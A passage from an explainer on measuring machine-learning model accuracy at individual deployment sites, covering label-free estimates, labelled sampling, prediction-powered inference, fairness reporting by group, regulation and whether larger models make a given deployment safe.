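A line fitted to the pooled data gives the wrong direction for the trend at a site with a negative slope. In the earlier three-site example, anyone who applied the pooled line to site C would put the stronger model's accuracy at 72% instead of 44% and choose the wrong model.

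Fitting the agreement line to site C's own images might not help. If the better models rely more on the background, they could agree more often as they become less accurate. In a two-class task, agreement can't distinguish very accurate models from very inaccurate ones. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, and two such models with 10% accuracy also agree on 82%. Baek and colleagues mention that other researchers had found negative correlations between ID and OOD accuracy, but leave them for future study.

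ATC's estimate is a proportion of images, so at small sites it has the same kind of sampling error as measured accuracy, in addition to any bias.

### Labelling a sample instead

The alternative is to label a random sample of the site's own images. For a margin of $d$ either way at 95% confidence, the number of independent labels needed is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{d^2},$$

where $a$ is the accuracy. If accuracy is near 80%, a margin of 5 points takes 246 labels and a margin of 10 points takes 62. If we have no idea of the accuracy beforehand, 385 labels are enough for a margin of 5 points. The number is about the same whether the site has ten thousand images or a million.

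To compare this with the label-free methods, we can ask how many labels would give the same average error. At 80% accuracy, about 35 labels would match the best method in the table on Camelyon17, and about 50 would on iWildCam. On FMoW, where accuracy is near 50%, matching the best method would take about 940 labels. The label-free methods therefore save a lot of labeling where accuracy follows a tight line, but very little elsewhere.

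An ecologist who needs ten seconds per photograph could label 246 photographs in about 41 minutes, taking one from each burst so that they are close to independent. All 48 iWildCam test cameras would need almost 12,000 labels. Medical labels take more work to collect, especially for rare diseases. Estimating a sensitivity near 80% to within 5 points takes 246 patients who have the disease. If only 2% of patients have it, a random sample would need about 12,300 patients to include that many.

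### Combining a few labels with many predictions

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to combine labelled and unlabelled data. Suppose a wildlife model has an average confidence of 90% on 10,000 unlabelled photographs from one camera. On a random sample of 200 labelled photographs from the same camera, its average confidence is 91% but its accuracy is 80%. The model is overconfident by 11 points on the sample, so we subtract 11 points from 90% and estimate its accuracy on the 10,000 photographs at 79%.

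*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula. Let $c_j$ be 1 if the model is right on case $j$ and 0 if it is wrong, and let $g_j$ be a prediction of $c_j$, such as the model's confidence. With $L$ labelled and $U$ unlabelled cases, the estimate is

$$\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j\in\text{unlabelled}} g_j+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j\in\text{labelled}}\left(c_j-\lambda g_j\right).$$

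The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the predictions count. The example used $\lambda=1$, while $\lambda=0$ gives the accuracy on the labelled sample alone. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because the labelled cases correct for the predictions' average error. Confident mistakes therefore don't bias it as they bias ATC.

The number of labels saved depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones at that site. With many unlabelled cases and the best choice of $\lambda$, a correlation of $\rho$ between $g$ and $c$ multiplies the number of labels needed by $1-\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.7 reduces 246 labels to 126, a correlation of 0.5 reduces them to 185, and a correlation of 0.2 reduces them to 237. At a site where the model is confidently wrong, the correlation is likely to be low, so the method saves few labels there.

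The labelled cases must be a random sample from the same site. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) studies language models that grade other models' answers. It shows that several ways of correcting predictions with labelled data become biased when true accuracy differs between the labelled data and the target data. A hospital that used another hospital's labels would have this problem.

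If a team can't label a full sample at every site, the label-free estimates can help it decide where to start. A sharp drop in confidence or agreement at one camera is a good reason to label its pictures first. But every camera should get at least a few labels, because confidence and agreement can both stay high where all the models make the same mistake.

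## What does fairness research teach about reporting results by group?

A team that has labelled cases from every site still has to decide which results to compare and what a gap between them means. Fairness researchers, who study whether models treat groups of people justly, have argued over both questions for years. Their work supports reporting results by site, but it also shows that a gap doesn't prove a model is at fault, and that a model can be unfair even when its results are equal.

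### How reporting by group became common

Disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a model's performance separately for each group, follows an older practice in medicine. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, point out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires clinical trial results broken down by race, gender and age. Face-recognition researchers had compared groups since the early 2000s, but one study did the most to make the practice widely known.

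*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that classified faces as male or female. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4% of the people in two existing test sets, so the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The table gives the error rates.

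| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The paper defines these rates as one minus the positive predictive value, but they are consistent with the overall figures only if they measure the share of each group that the service misclassified.

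Face++ did best on darker-skinned men and worst on darker-skinned women. Its error rate was 16.5% for all darker-skinned people and 21.3% for all women, so neither breakdown alone shows how badly it did on darker-skinned women. The overall rate also depends on who is in the test set. If the test set had the same mix of people as IJB-A, an older test set, and the error rate in each group stayed the same, Face++ would have had an overall error rate of about 3.3% instead of 10.0%.

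The African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and consistent and the members' skin types varied most. Error rates for darker-skinned women there were still between 23.8% and 36.0%. Microsoft's service made no errors on the other three groups, but the sample included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so its true error rate for them could have been as high as 12%.

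Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the services in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker women, but overall rates of only 8.7% and 6.6%. The contrast suggests that publicity pushed the three companies to act, but five companies are too few to be sure. The second test used the same portraits, so it doesn't show how much the services improved on everyday photographs.

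### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a model card of one or two pages with each model. The card describes the model's intended uses, test data and decision threshold, and gives results with confidence intervals for each group and for combinations of groups.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to cover instruments and environments as well as people, since a face detector's accuracy may depend on the camera's lens or the lighting. The format therefore also suits results by site. A card for a wildlife model could list accuracy by camera type, by habitat, and for infrared pictures within each habitat.

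One of their example cards describes a smile detector. It missed more smiles among men than among women, but when it reported a smile, it was wrong most often for older men. Another card compares two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. The first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better. A card is therefore valid for only one version of a model. A list of weak cameras is also valid for only one version, as the field camera in Wakayama showed.

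Developers usually write their own model cards, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's reliability depends on its author. They also recommend third-party audits.

### Design choices for people and for sites

Barocas and colleagues describe the decisions behind a disaggregated evaluation, mostly with examples from face recognition. Each decision has a counterpart when results are reported by camera, region or hospital.

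Developers who evaluate their own system know it and can test its parts separately. Outside evaluators often see only its outputs, but people may trust their results more. Hospitals are well placed to do outside evaluations because they hold the patients' records. Researchers at the University of Michigan, not Epic, published the poor results of Epic's first sepsis model there. If a small hospital doesn't have the staff for such a study, its supplier could provide the software and let the hospital choose the cases and publish the results.

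The evaluator also has to decide whether to test the whole system or one part. A face-recognition system can't identify a face that its detector has missed, so a test that uses only detected faces understates the errors. Many wildlife systems also find the animal first and then identify the species. If the detector misses most animals at a foggy camera, a species test on cropped pictures won't reveal those misses.

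Evaluators can group people by a social category such as race or by a visible property such as skin tone. Race matters because societies treat people differently based on it, but skin tone affects an image more directly. Similarly, a hospital's name identifies who is responsible for the patients, while the scanner model may be closer to the cause of an error. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports AUROC on brain scans by age, sex, race and scanner manufacturer. Most gaps were small, except mainly those between manufacturers on two kinds of MRI scan. Siemens machines had produced most of the scans used in pretraining. The paper concludes that the gaps probably reflect realistic variation in the data "rather than systematic model failure", but patients scanned on another manufacturer's machine could still get less accurate results.

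Choosing test data involves a trade-off between cost and coverage. Existing test sets are cheap but may include few people from the groups of interest. Records from the place where the system is used reflect real conditions, but rare groups may still be scarce. Collecting new data can fill those gaps but costs much more. A wildlife team, for example, could label a random sample of pictures from each camera to measure accuracy, then add extra night pictures to find out why one camera does badly. The extra pictures shouldn't count towards that camera's accuracy, because night pictures would then make up too much of its sample.

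Groups often differ in more than the characteristic under study. Barocas and colleagues cite a US government test in which face-recognition systems more often failed to match two photographs of the same person if that person was Asian. More time may have passed between the photographs in those pairs, which could explain the higher failure rate. Holding such conditions constant makes the comparison fairer but can hide a failure. Poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light would miss the problem. Similarly, a test on daytime pictures would miss a camera's failures in infrared. With enough data, evaluators can test a range of conditions and report results for each combination.

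The last choice is the metric, which should reflect who is harmed by each kind of error. If a system warns farmers about wild boar, a false alarm wastes an evening, while a missed boar can destroy part of the crop. When success rates are near 100%, Barocas and colleagues also favour reporting error rates instead, because readers barely notice a drop from 99% to 98%, even though it doubles the number of errors.

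The choice of metric can determine whether a gap appears. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared race groups at two hospitals using 117 chest X-ray models. No model showed a statistically significant difference in AUROC at either hospital. But false-positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6. The models ranked patients about equally well within each group, but a shared threshold produced more false alarms in one group. The paper recommends checking the threshold before retraining the model.

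### Does a fair model stay fair at a new hospital?

Gaps between groups can change when a model is used at a new hospital, so reporting by group only at the hospital that supplied the training data isn't enough. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. They measured the difference between groups in the error most likely to delay treatment. For a disease, this was the share of ill patients the model missed, and for the label "No Finding", it was the share of patients with a finding whom the model called healthy.

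On the Boston data, ordinary training left gaps of up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Special training methods could close much of the gap with little loss in AUROC. One such method, DANN, penalises a network if its internal features reveal the patient's group.

Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher AUROC on the outside data, for all 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic. The gaps between groups were less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, the gap between age groups in Boston had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap elsewhere, across networks. For collapsed lung, the correlation for the gap between groups defined by both sex and race was −0.50, so the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 combinations had a negative correlation, and three more had a positive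 one below 0.5.

In most of these comparisons, Yang and colleagues merged the five outside collections into one test set, so the gaps are also pooled figures. Collapsed lung appeared in 28.4% of the X-rays in one collection but 0.3% in another, so a gap in the merged data may not match the gap at any one hospital. The −0.50 result doesn't have this problem because it comes from the only collection that recorded race.

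In a separate example, a network trained only on Stanford X-rays to recognise "No Finding" wrongly cleared men and women at almost the same rate on Stanford X-rays, so it would have seemed fair if tested only on those. On Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 points for men, leaving women 3.2 points worse off.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model that would be fair at a new hospital without using data from that hospital. On average, choosing the model whose features contained the least information about patients' groups led to smaller gaps between groups at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. They report a P-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for this comparison, which overstates the evidence. The P-value appears to come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same 42 test settings, so drawing more resamples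 would make it even smaller without any new data.

Closing a gap can also make other measures worse. For "No Finding", fairer networks had larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched actual rates, and they had lower precision on average. A gap can also shrink only because the model gets worse for the better-served group, as happened in Mie when researchers trained a wildlife model with GroupDRO.

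Larger models can still have these gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a 2025 study, compared such a model with radiologists on 666 chest X-rays. The model matched or outperformed the radiologists on three conditions, with AUROCs from 0.917 to 0.938, but showed larger disparities between patient groups than they did.

Many studies still don't check whether accuracy differs between sites or groups. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that recognise standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested the model at an outside centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven broke down results by the mothers' characteristics, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five points.

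### Why a gap is not proof of unfairness

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups. Some groups have more cases that are hard to predict from the available data.

Suppose every X-ray is either clear or ambiguous, and the best possible model reads 95% of clear X-rays and 60% of ambiguous ones correctly in both groups. Ambiguous X-rays make up 10% of the total in group A and 40% in group B, where more patients have other lung diseases. The model's accuracy is then 91.5% in group A and 81% in group B. It treats identical X-rays identically, and nobody could raise the figure for group B without better images or other information. The cause of the gap may still be unjust, for example if people in group B live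 with more polluted air, but changing the model wouldn't remove it.

Equal accuracy across groups can hide worse treatment of one group. Suppose another model matches the best model except that it is right for only 83.3% of the clear X-rays in group A. Its accuracy is 81% in both groups, so a table by group shows no gap, but it makes errors on clear X-rays of group A patients that the best model would have avoided.

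Pfohl and colleagues suggest comparing each group with the whole population after reweighting the population to have that group's mix of cases. If $m$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, the difference for group $a$ is

$$T_a=\mathbb{E}[m\mid A=a]-M_a ,$$

where $M_a$ is the reweighted accuracy of the whole population. With the best model, $M_B$ is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%, so $T_B$ is zero and the mix of cases explains the gap. If the groups are equally large, the other model gets 88% of all clear X-rays right, which gives $M_A$ = 85.2% and $T_A$ = −4.2 points. The reweighted comparison therefore reveals the problem that equal accuracy concealed.

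The same calculation can compare hospitals with different patients or cameras with different species, but it can also make a bad model look acceptable. Suppose a model is right for only 40% of ambiguous X-rays because it saw few in training. Accuracy drops to 89.5% in group A and 73% in group B. $T$ is still zero because both groups have the same accuracy on each type of X-ray, even though better training could help group B most. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit. An evaluator shouldn't assume that a hard site will stay hard, since newer training images helped a lot in the worst region of the satellite benchmark.

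Choosing what to reweight requires a causal assumption. Reweighting by type of X-ray works if a given X-ray implies the same risk of disease in every group. If the disease looks the same in every group and only its prevalence differs, evaluators should reweight by diagnosis instead. If the same X-ray implies different risks in different groups, neither adjustment will generally remove the gap. In US census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the gap in model performance between racial and ethnic groups when predicting income, but generally not when predicting who had public health insurance.

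These methods also rely on correct labels and representative data. If doctors overlook a disease more often in one group and record those patients as healthy, a model that copies the doctors will look accurate while missing the same patients. Comparisons between hospitals have the same weakness when the hospitals diagnose sepsis differently.

### Small groups, missing labels and privacy

The number of groups multiplies as evaluators combine characteristics. Two sexes, four racial groups and five age bands make 40 combinations, and reporting each at five hospitals makes 200. Many of these groups would have only a few patients, and the shrinkage estimators described earlier can help with those. Leaving out the combinations is risky because it can hide failures like Face++'s poor performance on darker-skinned women.

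Data often don't record people's groups. Only two of the six X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used included race. A guess at someone's race or gender from a picture can be wrong, and it imposes a label that the person may reject. Mitchell and colleagues prefer labels that people chose for themselves, or a clear statement that the labels record only how others perceived those people.

Detailed tables can also expose individuals. If a hospital reports that its model missed the only patient with a certain combination of age, sex and ethnicity, people who know that patient may learn the diagnosis. Mitchell and colleagues mention differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can infer about one person. But the same amount of noise distorts a result from ten patients far more than one from a thousand, so results lose the most accuracy for the groups that evaluators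 already know least about.

### Where people and sites differ

Accuracy is calculated the same way for groups and sites, but sites are usually easier to record, since group labels can depend on people disclosing personal information or consenting to be labeled. Location data can still be sensitive, because a table of cameras that photographed a rare cat could help poachers.

The remedies differ too. A hospital can set its own threshold or choose another model, and few people would object. Setting different thresholds by race is far more contentious, even where it would equalise error rates.

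Sites also raise a sampling problem. A developer who tests a model on women and men can expect to meet both groups again, but the model may later be used at a hospital or on a camera that wasn't in the test. Accuracy on a forty-ninth camera could therefore be lower than the worst accuracy among 48 tested cameras. Yang and colleagues show that gaps between groups can also change at a new hospital, so patients need results by group within each hospital rather than separate tables for groups and hospitals.

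Not every accuracy gap between sites raises a question of justice. A pond camera that misidentifies ducks isn't unfair to anyone, but a model that fails at a hospital serving poor patients may add to a disadvantage they already have.

### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to state in their technical documentation how accurate the system is overall and for the specific groups of people it is meant to be used on. Instructions for users must also cover performance for these groups "when appropriate". Under strict conditions, the Act lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Developers must take account of the geographical setting of use in their training and test data, but they don't have to report results by hospital. Wildlife classifiers aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

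These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Those products included medical devices when the Act passed in 2024.

Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US FDA didn't require tests of medical AI at outside hospitals and relied on the maker's own assessment. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance recommends that makers report performance for relevant patient subgroups and explain how well their test data represent the patients, equipment and clinical sites where the device will be used. It also includes an example model card. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, so a hospital that wants results for its own patients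 may have to make them a condition of purchase.

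## Do gains in average robustness from larger models make a particular deployment safe?

A hospital that can't get results for its own patients may rely on a model's general record instead. Larger models trained on more varied data usually score higher on out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, so they are the better choice at most new sites. But a model with a higher average score can still make many errors at a site where nobody has tested it, so the average can't show that the model is safe there.

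Average robustness has improved, which gives some reason for reassurance. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) compared 98 image models in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* and found that accuracy on three standard OOD tests had risen by an average of 63 points. When a model is trained on hundreds of millions of photographs, some of them probably resemble the forest around a new camera, so fewer sites are unfamiliar to the model. It may also rely less on any single cue, because most misleading cues fail somewhere in so large a collection. Consistent with this, the inverse lines disappeared when Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models.

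Whether a better average helps the next site depends on how much sites differ. Suppose a model's accuracy averages 80% across sites, with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, one new site in twenty will fall below about 70%. Suppose a larger model averages 84%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If its accuracies also follow a bell curve, one site in twenty will fall below about 68%. The larger model is still the better choice for a site picked at random, but its accuracy at the worst sites is lower.

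Scale does not always improve performance on a given task. *Scaling laws* are formulas that predict how performance improves with model size, data and computing power. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes language tasks on which performance gets worse with scale, rises and then falls, or shows no trend.

### What a claim about one deployment needs

A safety claim needs an upper limit on the harm from errors at the site in question. If the model handles $n$ cases there, makes errors of type $k$ on a share $p_k$ of them, and each such error does harm $h_k$, the expected harm is

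$$H=n\sum_k h_k\,p_k .$$

To call a deployment safe is to claim that $H$ stays below a level that the people responsible have agreed to accept. Benchmarks don't measure $h_k$, which depends on what happens after an error, and they estimate $p_k$ for places other than the deployment site.

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays, 20 of them from patients with a collapsed lung, and its doctors consider a missed case 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. An older model misses 2 cases and raises 80 false alarms, so its accuracy is 91.8% and its harm is 2 × 50 + 80 = 180. A newer model misses 6 cases and raises 20 false alarms, which increases accuracy to 97.4% but also increases harm to 320.

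A tested site's error rate can be no higher than the pooled error rate divided by the site's share of the test cases. A site outside the test set has no share, so pooled accuracy puts no limit on its error rate, however accurate the model is elsewhere. Extending the result to a new site requires assuming that it resembles the tested ones. Studies that compare average progress with progress by place or application show how safe that assumption has been.

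### Household objects in Europe and Africa

Richards and colleagues tested their 98 models, from 16 architecture families, on two collections of photographs of everyday objects. Dollar Street has 38,000 images from homes in 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 images from six regions. They then fitted a line relating accuracy on each collection to accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test set | Improvement in accuracy | Slope against ImageNet accuracy | R² |
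|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs like the originals) | 37.7 points | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 63.0 points | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-Rendition (artistic versions of objects) | 73.4 points | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| ObjectNet (unusual poses and backgrounds) | 51.8 points | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| Dollar Street | 18.9 points | 0.53 | 0.93 |

Progress on Dollar Street was less than half of what someone would have expected from the first four tests. Accuracy on GeoDE rose by 33.5 points, also well below the average gain on the standard OOD tests.

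On Dollar Street, accuracy improved in both Europe and Africa, but almost twice as fast in Europe. The gap between them averaged 14.5 points for ResNets, a family of networks from 2015, and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, the gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points, and ImageNet accuracy didn't predict the size of a model's gap.

Richards and colleagues also write that the Dollar Street gap more than tripled between the weakest models and the best. If it ended at 17.0 points, it must have started below 6. ResNets already averaged 14.5, so most of the increase seems to have happened among models weaker than ResNets. A model that gets few images right anywhere can't have a large gap between regions, so part of the tripling may reflect how poor those models were.

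The scoring may exaggerate the gap too. Most of the models could answer only with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the researchers used a published list that matches each Dollar Street category to an ImageNet class. The only answer counted as correct for a picture labelled "washing clothes" is "washing machine", and for "doing dishes" it is "dishwasher". A model that recognises a bucket in a home without a washing machine gets no credit, and a better model is more likely to recognise the bucket. CLIP and similar models chose from Dollar Street's own category names, so the trend line mixes two scoring methods.

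The gap was slightly wider on average for larger models and for models trained on more data, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish a trend. Of five techniques meant to improve robustness, only AugMix clearly narrowed the gap on both collections compared with the baseline network, from 15.2 to 14.2 points on Dollar Street and from 5.0 to 3.1 on GeoDE.

More representative data helped far more. Retraining only the last layer of one network on Dollar Street raised its accuracy there from 23% to 77% and reduced the gap from 17.1 to 5.5 points. Some of that improvement must come from learning the category names, but the gap also fell on GeoDE, from 4.9 to 1.6 points, even though none of the retraining images came from GeoDE.

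The peer-reviewed version, *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (2024), reports the same slopes. Its title no longer refers to "real-world generalization", which is sensible because household photographs can't represent every use of a vision model.

### From ImageNet to practical tasks

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) compared applications instead of places. They retrained 19 models, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on each of six practical image datasets, carefully tuning the settings every time.

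Among models with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a 10-point gain on ImageNet came with gains of only 2.9 points on microscope images of proteins and 1.1 points on wildlife-camera photographs. The gain was 0.5 points for melanoma, 0.2 for diseased cassava leaves, 0.1 for diabetic eye disease and zero for satellite images.

Flat results can mean that a task is already nearly solved. Fang and colleagues checked this where they could by comparing their models with the winners of public competitions. On the eye images, the score measured agreement with doctors' ratings, with 1 being perfect. The winning entry scored 0.936. With extra data and other improvements, a 50-layer ResNet scored 0.896 and a 152-layer one scored 0.890, so there was room to improve, but the larger network did no better. Varying the colours and geometry of the training images raised the score by about 0.03 by itself.

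These results are consistent with accuracy on the line. The models were trained further on images from each task, so ImageNet accuracy isn't their in-distribution accuracy here. The wildlife test also used the same camera locations as the training set, so the slope of 0.11 doesn't describe the trend at new locations. The results do weaken the case for choosing a model for a hospital or a farm by its general benchmark score.

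Both studies are now dated. Their strongest models were versions of CLIP and networks of similar age, and developers have since trained much larger models on much more data.

### Do more data and larger models close the gaps?

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of data directly by training vision-language models of three sizes on 1, 10 or 100 billion image-text pairs from the web. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so the smaller datasets were repeated. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between income levels on Dollar Street and between regions on GeoDE.

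| Model size | Income gap: 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion | Region gap: 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Medium | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training on 100 billion pairs reduces disparities. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs shrank the gap between regions at every model size, by 0.5 points on average. But the gap between incomes shrank by 3.5 points for the small model, barely changed for the large one, and grew slightly for the medium one. With the most data, larger models had a smaller gap between regions but a larger gap between incomes. Such a model could therefore look fairer when compared by region while doing no better in poor households.

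The same study also found improvements for neglected groups that the benchmark average hid. Moving from 10 to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on established benchmarks, but it clearly improved results on tests of cultural diversity. The medium model's accuracy at guessing where a Dollar Street photograph came from, after seeing ten examples per place, rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Seven languages that together made up only 0.8% of the data, including Telugu and Swahili, gained more than widely used ones, and this difference grew with model size. A model's gain in a language had little to do with how well it already did in that language.

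These gains depend on which data developers keep. When Wang and colleagues used CLIP to select 5 billion high-quality English pairs, results improved on Western-centric tests but got worse on tests of cultural diversity. Raising each of seven languages to 1% of the training data greatly improved results in those languages and made results in the others slightly worse. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found large differences between regions in three widely used collections of images and captions, even for common things such as houses and roads. A larger collection of this kind may not add the variety that a particular site needs.

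Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that researchers usually measure language models' scaling laws on aggregate test sets. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites work by Held's team in which larger models widened the performance gap between some varieties of English, even with the same amount of training data.

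Most evidence on newer vision-language models is broken down by task rather than by site. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models on operational video. Across four model families, the largest model scored an average of 7.5 points higher than the smallest at locating events in time. The largest model was also better at locating objects in three families. In the fourth, it did worse because it gave its answers in the wrong format, which an automated monitoring system might also fail to read. No model exceeded 55.7% average overlap between the predicted and actual time span of an event, though the paper cautions that further scaling might change this.

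*USAI-Quant* (2026) comes closer to reporting results by site. It tested vision-language models on questions about satellite images of cities, and accuracy varied between cities with no consistent link to their size. Cities with low accuracy usually had poorer OpenStreetMap records, which the benchmark uses to work out the correct answers. Some of the models' apparent errors there may therefore be errors in the map.

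None of these studies plots accuracy at individual hospitals or cameras against models' general capability, so we can't tell from them how often a stronger current model does worse than a weaker one at a whole site.

### Why gaps can widen and then narrow

The conflicting results could come from the same process at different stages. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that language models' recall of scholarly references rose along an S-shaped curve with model size and with how often researchers write about a topic. It estimated topic frequency from a public index of publications because the models' training data was not available.

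Suppose accuracy follows the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $z$ is always 2 units higher for a common topic than for a rare one. As models grow, $z$ rises by the same amount for both.

| | Rare topic | Common topic | Gap | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1.8% | 11.9% | 10 points | 1.1 |
| Medium model | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46 points | 2.7 |
| Large model | 88.1% | 98.2% | 10 points | 6.6 |

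The gap would widen from small to medium models and then narrow from medium to large ones, so studies of different size ranges would reach opposite conclusions about scale. Wang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. With the most data, their large model still misclassified 47% of Dollar Street images, and its income gap stayed near 32 points. On GeoDE it misclassified only 5%, and its region gap was under 3 points. The two collections also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't test the explanation.

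*Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (2026) found that video models' knowledge of tourist attractions was fairly even across regions, though most scores were only 3 to 4 out of 5. The paper suggests two possible reasons for the evenness. The models may be at an early stage where they do about equally poorly everywhere, in which case gaps could appear as they improve. Alternatively, repeatedly refining the whole video during generation may keep errors from building up, so the gaps might never appear.

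The ratio of error rates in the last column matters more for safety than the gap in percentage points. The error rate on the rare topic falls from 98% to 12%, but it becomes 6.6 times the rate on the common topic. Someone who sets up checks based on the common topic's 2% error rate would be badly unprepared for the rare one.

### When the training data are unknown

Outsiders can't measure ID accuracy for a model whose developer keeps its training data secret, so they often use a general benchmark score instead. The slope then depends partly on which benchmark they choose. Models may also have trained on different sites, so a camera could be in one model's training data but not in another's, and their points on the plot wouldn't be comparable.

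Public test sets may also be in the training data. Suppose a model's accuracy at a new camera is 70%, but it has memorised half of the published pictures and gets 98% of those right. Its measured accuracy would be 84%. If larger models memorise more, the score could rise with size even if they were no better at new cameras. Developers can prevent much of this. Wang and colleagues removed from their training data images that appear in any of more than 90 common tests.

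The model used at a site may also differ from the one tested on the benchmark. Santamaria and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning CLIP (training it further on a specific task) makes it generalise less well and become more prone to spurious correlations. A wildlife team that fine-tunes a robust model on its own photographs should therefore retest the model before using it in another region.

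A hospital can test a model on recent patients whose records have never left its own systems, without having to work out what counts as out-of-distribution for that model. The model can't have memorised those cases, and the result applies directly to the place where people will use the model.

### Could a better model do more harm?

People might check a model less when it makes fewer errors overall, including at the sites where it still fails. Suppose they review a share $c$ of the model's answers and correct every error in those answers. If the error rate is $e$, the share of answers with an uncorrected error is $e(1-c)$.

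At a typical site, a new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%, and the share of answers reviewed falls from 80% to 40%. Uncorrected errors rise from 2% to 3% of cases. At a site where the error rate stays at 20%, the same cut in reviews raises uncorrected errors from 4% to 12%. To keep uncorrected errors from rising, the typical site would have to review at least 60% of the new model's answers, and the second site would have to keep reviewing 80%.

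This is only a calculation with invented review rates. Richards, Fang and Wang tested models, not the people who use them, so their results don't show that better models get less scrutiny. To find out, researchers would need to record how often staff at several sites check or overrule a model's answers before and after an upgrade. A hospital can avoid the problem by setting its review rate in advance and changing it only after local tests.

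### Local tests, monitoring and limits of use

Local validation can put an upper limit on a model's error rate at a particular site, which benchmarks can't do. If the model makes no errors on $n$ independent random cases from the site, we can be 95% confident that its error rate there is below $e$ once $(1-e)^n\le 0.05$. Ruling out an error rate of 5% takes 59 cases with no errors, 93 with one or 124 with two. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 cases with no errors.

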